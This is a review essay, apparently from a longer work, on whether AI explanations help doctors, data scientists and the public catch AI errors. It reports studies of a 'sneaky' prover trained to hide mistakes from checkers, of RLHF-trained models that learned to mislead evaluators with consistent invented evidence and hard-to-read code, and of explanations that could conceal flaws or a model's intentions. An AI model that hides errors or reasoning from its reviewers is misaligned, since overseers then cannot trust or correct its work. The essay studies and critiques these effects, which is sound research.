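*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people believed something false, which is closer to error detection than a rating of quality is. In the study, 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group also saw an explanation written by the language model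 GPT-3. The AI's label was wrong about half the time. The researchers call those cases "deceptive", although GPT-3 was only completing a sentence such as "This is TRUE because…" about a false headline.

Wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. The explanations added an estimated 0.32 points to belief in false headlines and 0.72 points to disbelief in true ones. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected, and people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with false explanations.

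The finding in the paper's title is less secure. False explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. The difference may also be partly a result of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a false one.

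*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study, has 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it includes a second group who judged trivia. For trivia, adding a false explanation to a wrong verdict had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less persuading about things that matter little to them. But at least one trivia item had the wrong answer marked as correct. The paper's example of a deceptive explanation says that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, which is true.

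Neither version of the study tested jargon directly. The false and honest explanations had similar word counts and reading levels, so length and readability probably don't explain why their effects differed. Danry and colleagues later analyzed the false explanations and found that longer ones were less effective at making people doubt true headlines. Belief in the headline was 0.03 points higher for each extra word. Easier-to-read explanations were slightly more effective (p = 0.05). Neither pattern appeared for false headlines. The study used only 28 headlines, so one or two unusual explanations could have produced these results. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the densest false explanation is the most persuasive.

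Participants were also somewhat able to notice bad logic. The evidence in one false explanation for the headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" was that it was planning a bus tour under another name. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the headline was true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support them than when it did. There was no significant difference for true headlines. Any text that looks like a reason may have some effect, but people also responded to the content of the explanations, at least for false headlines.

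### From ratings to errors caught

Most of these studies measured how good, clear or believable something seemed, not how many errors people caught. But the candle experiments allow a rough estimate of how often a reviewer might reject an explanation. If the reviewer rejects every explanation that they rate 3 or lower for satisfaction, and the ratings follow bell curves with the averages and spread that Cruz and Lombrozo report, the rejection rates would be as follows.

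| | Circular explanations rejected | Complete explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No jargon | 65% | 31% |
| Jargon added | 50% | 32% |
| Jargon in place of plain words | 56% | 39% |

On these assumptions, adding jargon would lower the detection rate by 15 points and leave the false alarm rate almost unchanged. Replacing plain words with jargon would lower the detection rate and raise the false alarm rate. In signal detection terms, either change would reduce sensitivity, not just make people more willing to accept what they read.

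Real detection rates could be quite different, because reviewers can find an explanation satisfying without accepting it. In the first three of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. Jargon that raises satisfaction might therefore lead to more referrals and fewer accepted errors in organisations that let reviewers refer difficult cases to a specialist, but to more accepted errors where reviewers have to decide alone.

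People told to look for mistakes may read more suspiciously than people asked to rate their satisfaction, much as the follow-up question made participants in these experiments more critical. The question about candles and cancer also took the conclusion for granted, so participants had no reason to doubt it.

Circular explanations also have a different flaw from wrong AI answers. A circular explanation explains nothing, but it may contain nothing false, and its conclusion may be right. A wrong AI answer may come with a detailed explanation that has an error in one step. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon did not make detailed explanations more satisfying, so their results give little reason to expect it to make such an answer more appealing. Jargon could still hide the error by making the faulty step harder to understand. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal this, because a reader who has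 missed the error has no reason to be dissatisfied.

Belief ratings, like those for the news headlines, are better evidence. If an explanation increases belief in a false claim, some readers are presumably closer to accepting it. But, as with the apartment prices, we can't tell from an average whether many people shifted slightly or a few changed their minds completely. Only the second would have much effect on the number of errors that people accept.

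### An experiment that would measure detection

A direct test would start with an AI system's own answers, some right and some wrong. Specialists would write three explanations of each answer, all with the same steps and mistakes: one in plain language, one in technical terms throughout, and one that adds irrelevant technical phrases to the plain version. In the earlier medical report example, the plain version would say "producing almost no urine" instead of "anuric".

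The technical and plain versions should be about the same length. This will sometimes be impossible, because a technical term often replaces a whole phrase. The researchers could then pad the technical version with neutral words, or include both a longer and a shorter plain version. Another group would see only the answers.

Participants with and without relevant training would accept each answer, reject it or refer it to an expert, and then mark any step they thought was wrong. The marks would help separate participants who found the error from those who rejected a wrong answer only because the vocabulary annoyed them. Only half the participants should rate their satisfaction, and only after these decisions, in case expecting to give a rating changes how people read.

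The results would help show why jargon matters. If technical language mainly impresses people, the irrelevant phrases should raise acceptance about as much as the full technical version. If it mainly prevents understanding, the full technical version should impair checking more than the phrases do, and untrained readers should have trouble marking the faulty step. If Cruz and Lombrozo are right that readers expect jargon to fill gaps, detection should fall most for missing steps. Participants already found these the hardest flaw to spot in Park and colleagues' moral scenarios. Trained readers might do better with the technical version than with the plain one, because an exact term can make a mistake easier to identify.

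The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person judged several. They would also need many different answers. Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments each had more than 700 participants but only three topics, so they could show an effect on those topics but not estimate its size for technical explanations in general.

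## Attempts to make explanations easier to check

Plain wording is only one way to make an explanation easier to check. Researchers have also rearranged explanations on the screen and trained language models to write solutions that weaker checkers can follow. A new layout can leave an explanation's content unchanged, in which case any improvement in checking comes from how people read it. Training can change which errors a model makes and how hard they are to spot, so its effects are harder to interpret.

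### Diagrams, code and one step at a time

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four layouts of the same solutions to school mathematics problems. The first was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The third wrote the steps as lines of simple code, and the fourth drew them as a diagram that connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. All but the ordinary text also kept the problem beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

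The 125 participants were undergraduates. Each judged ten solutions in a single layout, with no time limit, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

Only one of the ten solutions was correct. The other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a unit conversion mistake. Someone who rejected every solution unread would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout.

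| Layout | Correct judgements | Possible detection rate | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 71–82% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 78–90% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 81–92% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 84–95% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The share of correct solutions limits the possible detection rates. If everyone with ordinary text accepted the correct solution, they must have rejected (73.5 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 70.6% of the wrong ones. If nobody accepted it, they must have rejected 81.7%. The whole range for the diagram is above 81.7%, so people with the diagram rejected more wrong solutions. They may also have rejected more correct ones. Each person judged only one correct solution, and the resulting 31 or so judgements per layout are too few to measure the false alarm rate well.

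How often people found the faulty step is better evidence, because someone who has merely become more suspicious won't know where the error is. People found it 19 percentage points more often with the diagram than with ordinary text. All three new layouts did better than ordinary text on both measures, though the advantage of the step-at-a-time layout was only just statistically significant. The differences in accuracy among the new layouts were not significant, so the study gives no firm reason to prefer diagrams to code. It also doesn't show that any layout saves time, since times varied a great deal between people and no two layouts differed significantly.

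Zhou and colleagues say that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per person, nine wrong and nine correct, which would have tired participants. But they could have given each person five correct solutions and five wrong ones, and varied the kinds of error from person to person. Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, participants also had an unusually strong reason to stay alert.

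The new layouts changed several things at once, so the gains could have come from the colours, the summary of key numbers or the steps themselves. The colours follow an earlier method that highlights the facts behind each reasoning step, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test the colours separately. There is also little evidence on explanations that let readers choose when to reveal more detail, though Zhou and colleagues cite a study of clinical diagnosis systems in which layered explanations reduced overload and helped users rely on the systems appropriately.

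Participants were also much better at school mathematics than the children the problems were written for. A clear layout probably helped them keep track of steps they already understood. It may help less when readers don't understand the steps themselves, such as integration by parts.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Training that rewards only right answers does nothing to keep the working readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as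 many errors checking these solutions as checking those from less heavily trained versions of the model.

The researchers then tried to train a strong model, the "prover", to write solutions that a much weaker model, the "verifier", could check. They wanted the system to have "completeness", meaning that the prover gets the right answer and the verifier accepts it, and "soundness", meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. In the terms used for human readers, a verifier that met both conditions would have no false alarms and a perfect detection rate, though real models only approach this.

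The training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, so that it learned to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
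3. They added the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training material and began again from fresh copies of both models.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem. Each solution's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the average for the four.

| Answer | Verifier's score, compared with average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
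| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The pressure to write clearly comes from the third row, where a right answer with unconvincing working gets the same penalty as a wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The third-round arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see that 5 is the wrong multiplier for Shawna's age.

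To find out whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were right, and the main test collected 15,983 judgements. Checkers became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and checkers judged the two models' solutions about equally accurately. The method therefore kept solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start.

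OpenAI reports that the method improved correctness half as much as training for right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with the method and 80% without it. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

The short time limit probably made legibility look more important than it would be for an unhurried reviewer. The instructions warned checkers that they might not have time to read everything, so they may have judged longer solutions less accurately partly because they couldn't finish them. The scoring could also have exaggerated the importance of legibility. The researchers' grader marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, but the instructions told checkers to judge the whole solution. If the human results used the same grades, a checker who rejected a right answer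 because the working was gibberish counted as mistaken.

The main test also left out the sneaky prover's solutions. Only an earlier pilot with ten people included them, and those people caught fewer of the errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may have been flawed, because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month and may have grown tired or learned. But if the result is right, the training that produced clear solutions also produced a model better at hiding mistakes from people.

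### Training a model to win approval

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the chatbot to raise that predicted approval. If raters miss some errors, this training can reward answers that look right but are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

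The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two sources of approval. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because their evaluators usually relied on a few such tests.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
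| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more correct, but people accepted many more of their mistakes. The overall share of wrong judgements also rose, from 31.3% to 45.7% for programs, so accepting correct outputs more often didn't make up for the missed mistakes. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests.

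Training removed some of the signs that a model's answer was wrong. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Wrong answers are harder for a reviewer to catch when the arguments for them don't contradict themselves.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the earlier model's, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions (named blocks of code that do one job). Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's denser program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%. It was clearly organised, and the evaluator could easily find the error.

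Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward tricks. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They say they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings, but argue that the bugs are serious in themselves.

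Even if the training was faulty, people still accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, so outputs can become harder to check without becoming more correct. It is now uncertain whether normal training on human approval has this effect, and how large the effect is. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models that judged arithmetic answers caught fewer errors after further training on preferences. This offers some separate support, but those judges weren't people.

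Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which caused a much smaller rise in accepted errors. The arguments these models gave on the reading task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. Unconvincing explanations can keep people from accepting wrong answers while making it hard for them to recognise right ones. So this result need not conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness made solutions harder to check. They measured accuracy on both right and wrong answers, so their results would show any difficulty in recognising right ones.

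### Whether readable reasoning has to cost correctness

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss in accuracy, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem without having to explain it, and a second could turn its working into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer.

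| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both | 22.3% |

The separate translator removed almost all of the performance loss. The size of the loss in the last row may not be typical, because Kim and Lee used small, old models and a single set of school mathematics problems. They also point out that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main reason it did so badly.

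Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them better. Readers may still miss errors in a shorter, more structured translation.

Attempts to score readability automatically have the same problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) rates reasoning traces on length, repetition and changes of direction, and on whether a weaker model can finish the problem from a partial trace. A trace loses points for doubling back, which makes it harder to follow. But restarts can also serve as warnings, so a trace could score higher with those warnings removed.

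These experiments suggest that a model can give a readable explanation without becoming less accurate, as long as it can reason separately first. They don't show whether the reasoning trace can also stay readable without making the model less accurate, which matters if people want to inspect the reasoning the model actually used.

### Clearer but less faithful

A rewritten explanation may describe reasoning that the model never did. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that its answer matches the solver's, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. The translation could still be unfaithful in the usual sense, by misrepresenting how the solver reached its answer. For example, the solver might have guessed the answer from a familiar pattern, and the translator might then have written a derivation.

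This does little harm to someone who only has to accept or reject a mathematical answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets people check a solution, from explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning. Someone who wants to know whether a model is taking shortcuts or hiding its intentions needs explainability. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good could encourage the model to conceal its intentions there. With a separate translator, the reasoning doesn't have to be trained this way, and the original trace remains available to anyone who needs it.

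More seriously, the rewriting may hide a flaw from a reviewer. When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to write an argument that ends in the wrong answer. In the mathematical version of Kim and Lee's game, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing argument, even when the answer is wrong. The reward they used in training partly corrects this by penalising above-average arguments for wrong answers in proportion to how convincing they are. But it also penalises below-average ones, so it doesn't encourage the translator to make the error obvious.

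A full derivation of a wrong answer must contain a flaw, but a translator can move the flaw or leave out the faulty step. Such omissions are easier to make in shorter translations, and they were the hardest flaws to spot in the moral-scenario experiment.

The diagrams tested by Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem because the researchers controlled the content. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label every fact, step and calculation, including the faulty step, before a model placed the labelled material in a fixed template. A chatbot that draws a diagram of its own reasoning has no label for an error it hasn't detected. It might correct the error without telling the reader, or introduce a new one. The benefit in the experiment depends on the diagram copying the reasoning faithfully, and an everyday system would have to do this without knowing where the errors are.

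### Plain-language versions of technical displays

The same risk applies when a language model describes a chart or heatmap in everyday words. Many of these displays are hard for ordinary users to read. One common chart, for example, has a dot for every case in a dataset and uses position and colour to show how much each input variable raised or lowered the prediction. A manager reading it could easily mistake a pattern across all customers for the reason behind one customer's result.

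Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested written descriptions of these displays with 128 people, across seven decision scenarios and five ways of explaining a model. Participants saw displays with and without a description, which GPT-5.6 Sol generated from the image and some background information. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios, and people who had seen the fewest such displays gained the most.

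These are only ratings, though, and the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues showed how misleading ratings of understanding can be. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure understanding objectively. A statistical analysis linked part of the rise in trust to the rise in perceived understanding, but this doesn't show that people trusted the AI more because they knew more about it.

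Earlier studies of similar tools have much the same limitation. Truss and colleagues report that one study, with 56 participants, measured ease of use and clarity, and that another measured how convincing people found the descriptions. They also note that systems that let users ask questions about a model have improved performance on objective tasks. These systems let readers request only the detail they need, but readers have to know what to ask.

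A description can also add errors of its own by misrepresenting a chart that may already misrepresent the model. A description of the X-ray heatmap that shades a hospital's printed label instead of the lung could read "the system focused on a small number of highly relevant areas", which sounds reassuring and conceals the problem. If it instead read "the system relied mainly on the printed label and hardly at all on the lung", someone with no experience of heatmaps would see at once that something was wrong.

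Both descriptions are in plain language and about the same length, so researchers could learn little from average clarity ratings about which kind a system produces. To measure how well people check, they would need displays from both sound and faulty models. They would then count how many of each kind people rejected when given the display alone, the description alone, or both. They could also ask the model that writes the descriptions to list anything in the display that counts against the prediction, as the two-sided explanations did for exam answers.

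## Specialists using explanations in their own work

Most readers in the experiments so far were members of the public or students. Professionals ought to do better with dense explanations, but to check an AI output they may need to know both the subject, such as what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, and the explanation method, such as what the red shading on a heatmap means. A radiologist may read scans very well and heatmaps badly, while the engineer who built the heatmap may do the opposite. Even a background in AI may not teach people how to read the explanation, since people with AI training also trust unexplained numbers too much.

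### Data scientists and a doctored dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company use standard explanation tools. Each person got a printed tutorial on their tool and a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input variable, so charts of the curves show how the model works. The other five used SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, to explain a different model of almost the same accuracy.

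The researchers had added common faults to the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the predictions spike at age 38. They then asked about the affected variables, and counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
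|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average, but the first two rows inflate that average. The problems in those rows were not faults in the data, and an experienced analyst could have raised either without understanding the charts. Participants found the other four, which were in the data, in only 11 of 44 chances, or 25%.

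Some participants saw the spike at age 38 and explained it away. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, but this participant took the model's mistake for a fact about incomes. Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. That check could not reveal the problem because it used the same doctored ages.

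Other misreadings came from not understanding the charts. One participant said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. The charts also used different scales. One person complained about this, but many others didn't notice and misjudged how much each variable had contributed. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

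Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners about the same data and models. About half saw scrambled charts, which showed the least important variables as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready to deploy. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately say what its scores meant.

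People using the additive model, which had the simpler display, read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. They also had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. The harder display therefore had some disadvantages even for professionals, though the tools also explained different models.

People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts better and to think the model less ready for deployment. They may have been better at detecting faults, or just more critical in general. The survey can't show which, because every model came from doctored data and caution was always the right response. Experience also didn't reliably predict how an individual would respond. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts.

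The results show that being familiar with machine learning doesn't guarantee that someone can read its explanations. Neither part of the research had a group that worked without an explanation tool, so we can't conclude that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults.

### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

Clinicians, by contrast, usually know far more about the subject than about the method. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmap-style explanations would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some saw the AI's predictions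 with explanations, and others saw only the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI with explanations raised this baseline by 4.4 points. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by about 9 points with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Explanations therefore recovered about two of the eleven lost points, too few to count as protection.

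The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed a biased AI relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any clinician would know that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, so lack of medical knowledge can't be the reason the explanations failed. The heatmaps may have been hard to interpret. A clinician who sees shading over a bone has to know that the shading marks what drove the prediction, and then work out which property of the bone mattered. Clinicians may also have barely looked at the heatmaps. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training half the clinicians to read heatmaps, or by telling half of them in words that the AI had relied on bone density.

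This result fits poorly with the idea that explanations help by raising doubt, because the explanation contained a good reason for doubt and trained readers mostly acted as if it didn't.

Other medical trials provide less evidence about catching errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. These scores cover all the scans, so they don't show how the neurosurgeons did when the AI was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct AI advice, so it couldn't test whether explanations help people catch errors.

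### Written explanations beside heatmaps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared heatmaps with text explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI, which suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The X-rays were split into four sets of 20, each with a different kind of explanation, and participants believed that a different AI was assisting them with each set.

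| | No explanation | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per X-ray | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| Average preference (1 = best, 4 = worst) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |

Text explanations were the most popular format, but when the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, the text-only group was more accurate than the other two by about the same amounts. Across all cases, the differences cancelled out. In signal detection terms, text seems mainly to have made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI.

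One possible reason is that the text read as if a colleague had written it, because the model had learned from real radiology reports and used clinicians' own technical language. Participants also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Three radiologists had rated how much true information each explanation contained. In a hypothetical case, the text for a wrong suggestion might correctly describe a cloudy patch in the left lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is a build-up of fluid. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate explanation, people who saw the text were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. Knowledge of the subject may even have made them more likely to accept the wrong suggestion, since a clinician who checked the X-ray would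 have found the patch in the location described.

Combining text with a heatmap worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In these cases, the combination beat no explanation by 6.3 points, text alone by 7.1 and heatmaps alone by 4.5. It also took almost no longer to use than text alone, so the display with the most information did not hurt checking the most.

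A clinician can't know in advance whether the explanation will match the advice in accuracy. Wrong suggestions generally came with much less accurate explanations, but Kayser and colleagues chose cases so that good and poor explanations were about equally common. Matched cases may be more common in ordinary use, which would make the combination more helpful there than it was over the whole experiment.

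### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for long explanations with professional readers. In the study, 101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

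| Format | Average words | AI's (first) diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Where the last column gives a range, the figure depended on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong.

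Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, though they followed correct ones more often (91–94% compared with 81–90%).

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice to follow, because GPT-4 got one more case right in that format than when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. A statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, a difference that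 was not significant. They point out that this second test discards the cases where the format could have mattered most. The reasoning may therefore have helped, but the evidence that it helped radiologists catch errors is weak and comes from only four wrong diagnoses.

The two long formats had about the same number of words but very different results, so length can't explain the difference. The list results also count against the LSAT experiment's suggestion that explanations work better when they discuss every option. The list covered five diagnoses, yet most radiologists stuck with its first choice when that was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. Another possible reason is that the list argued for each diagnosis and never against the first, unlike the two-sided explanations in the exam-problem experiment.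 The AI's errors were also on partly different cases in each format, and the list's errors may have been more believable.

In this experiment, radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did 13 points better than those without AI on cases from their own subspecialty. Across all radiologists and cases, the improvement was 12 points, so deeper knowledge of the subject made little difference to the benefit. All the formats used ordinary medical prose, so readers needed little knowledge of explanation methods, though they would still need to know that the reasoning might not reflect how the AI reached its answer.

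### Physicians and the public

In MIT's report on a study of skin disease, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) says that clinicians caught AI errors that misled non-experts. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

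| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations look best in the last column only because the AI was usually right. In every row, people lost 1.5 to 1.7 points on the AI's errors for each point they gained on its correct answers. The explanations made people follow the AI more closely without making them noticeably better at telling when to follow it. If these gains and losses stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would lower overall accuracy once more than about 39% of its predictions were wrong.

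The public had neither kind of knowledge. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and the advantage of written explanations over heatmaps and similar images was most noticeable when the quality was low. GPT-4V applied real criteria too loosely more often than it invented symptoms, which was rare. For instance, it described a harmless mole as lopsided in the way that a melanoma is. Someone who has never compared many moles can't tell how lopsided a mole has to be to suggest melanoma.

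In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses. AI suggestions raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis from 11.5% to about 33%. They gained most from the prediction alone, and Zewe reports that written explanations helped them least. A physician may recognise a disease once someone names it, so an explanation may add little.

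Xu, the study's lead author, suggests in Zewe's report that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. This may be true of experienced dermatologists, but these physicians' own first diagnosis was right only about one time in nine. Their resistance to wrong advice is also less impressive because they had few correct answers to lose. Even if wrong advice had made them get every case wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by about 11.5 points, assuming they did no better than usual on those cases. That is less than the smallest fall among the public, which was 14.6 points. The physicians could also add the AI's suggestion to their own, while the public had to choose one of two answers.

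Zewe's report contrasts physicians with the public, but the two groups also did different tasks, used different AIs and answered in different ways, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who are a much better comparison group for measuring that effect.

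### Deciding before the AI does

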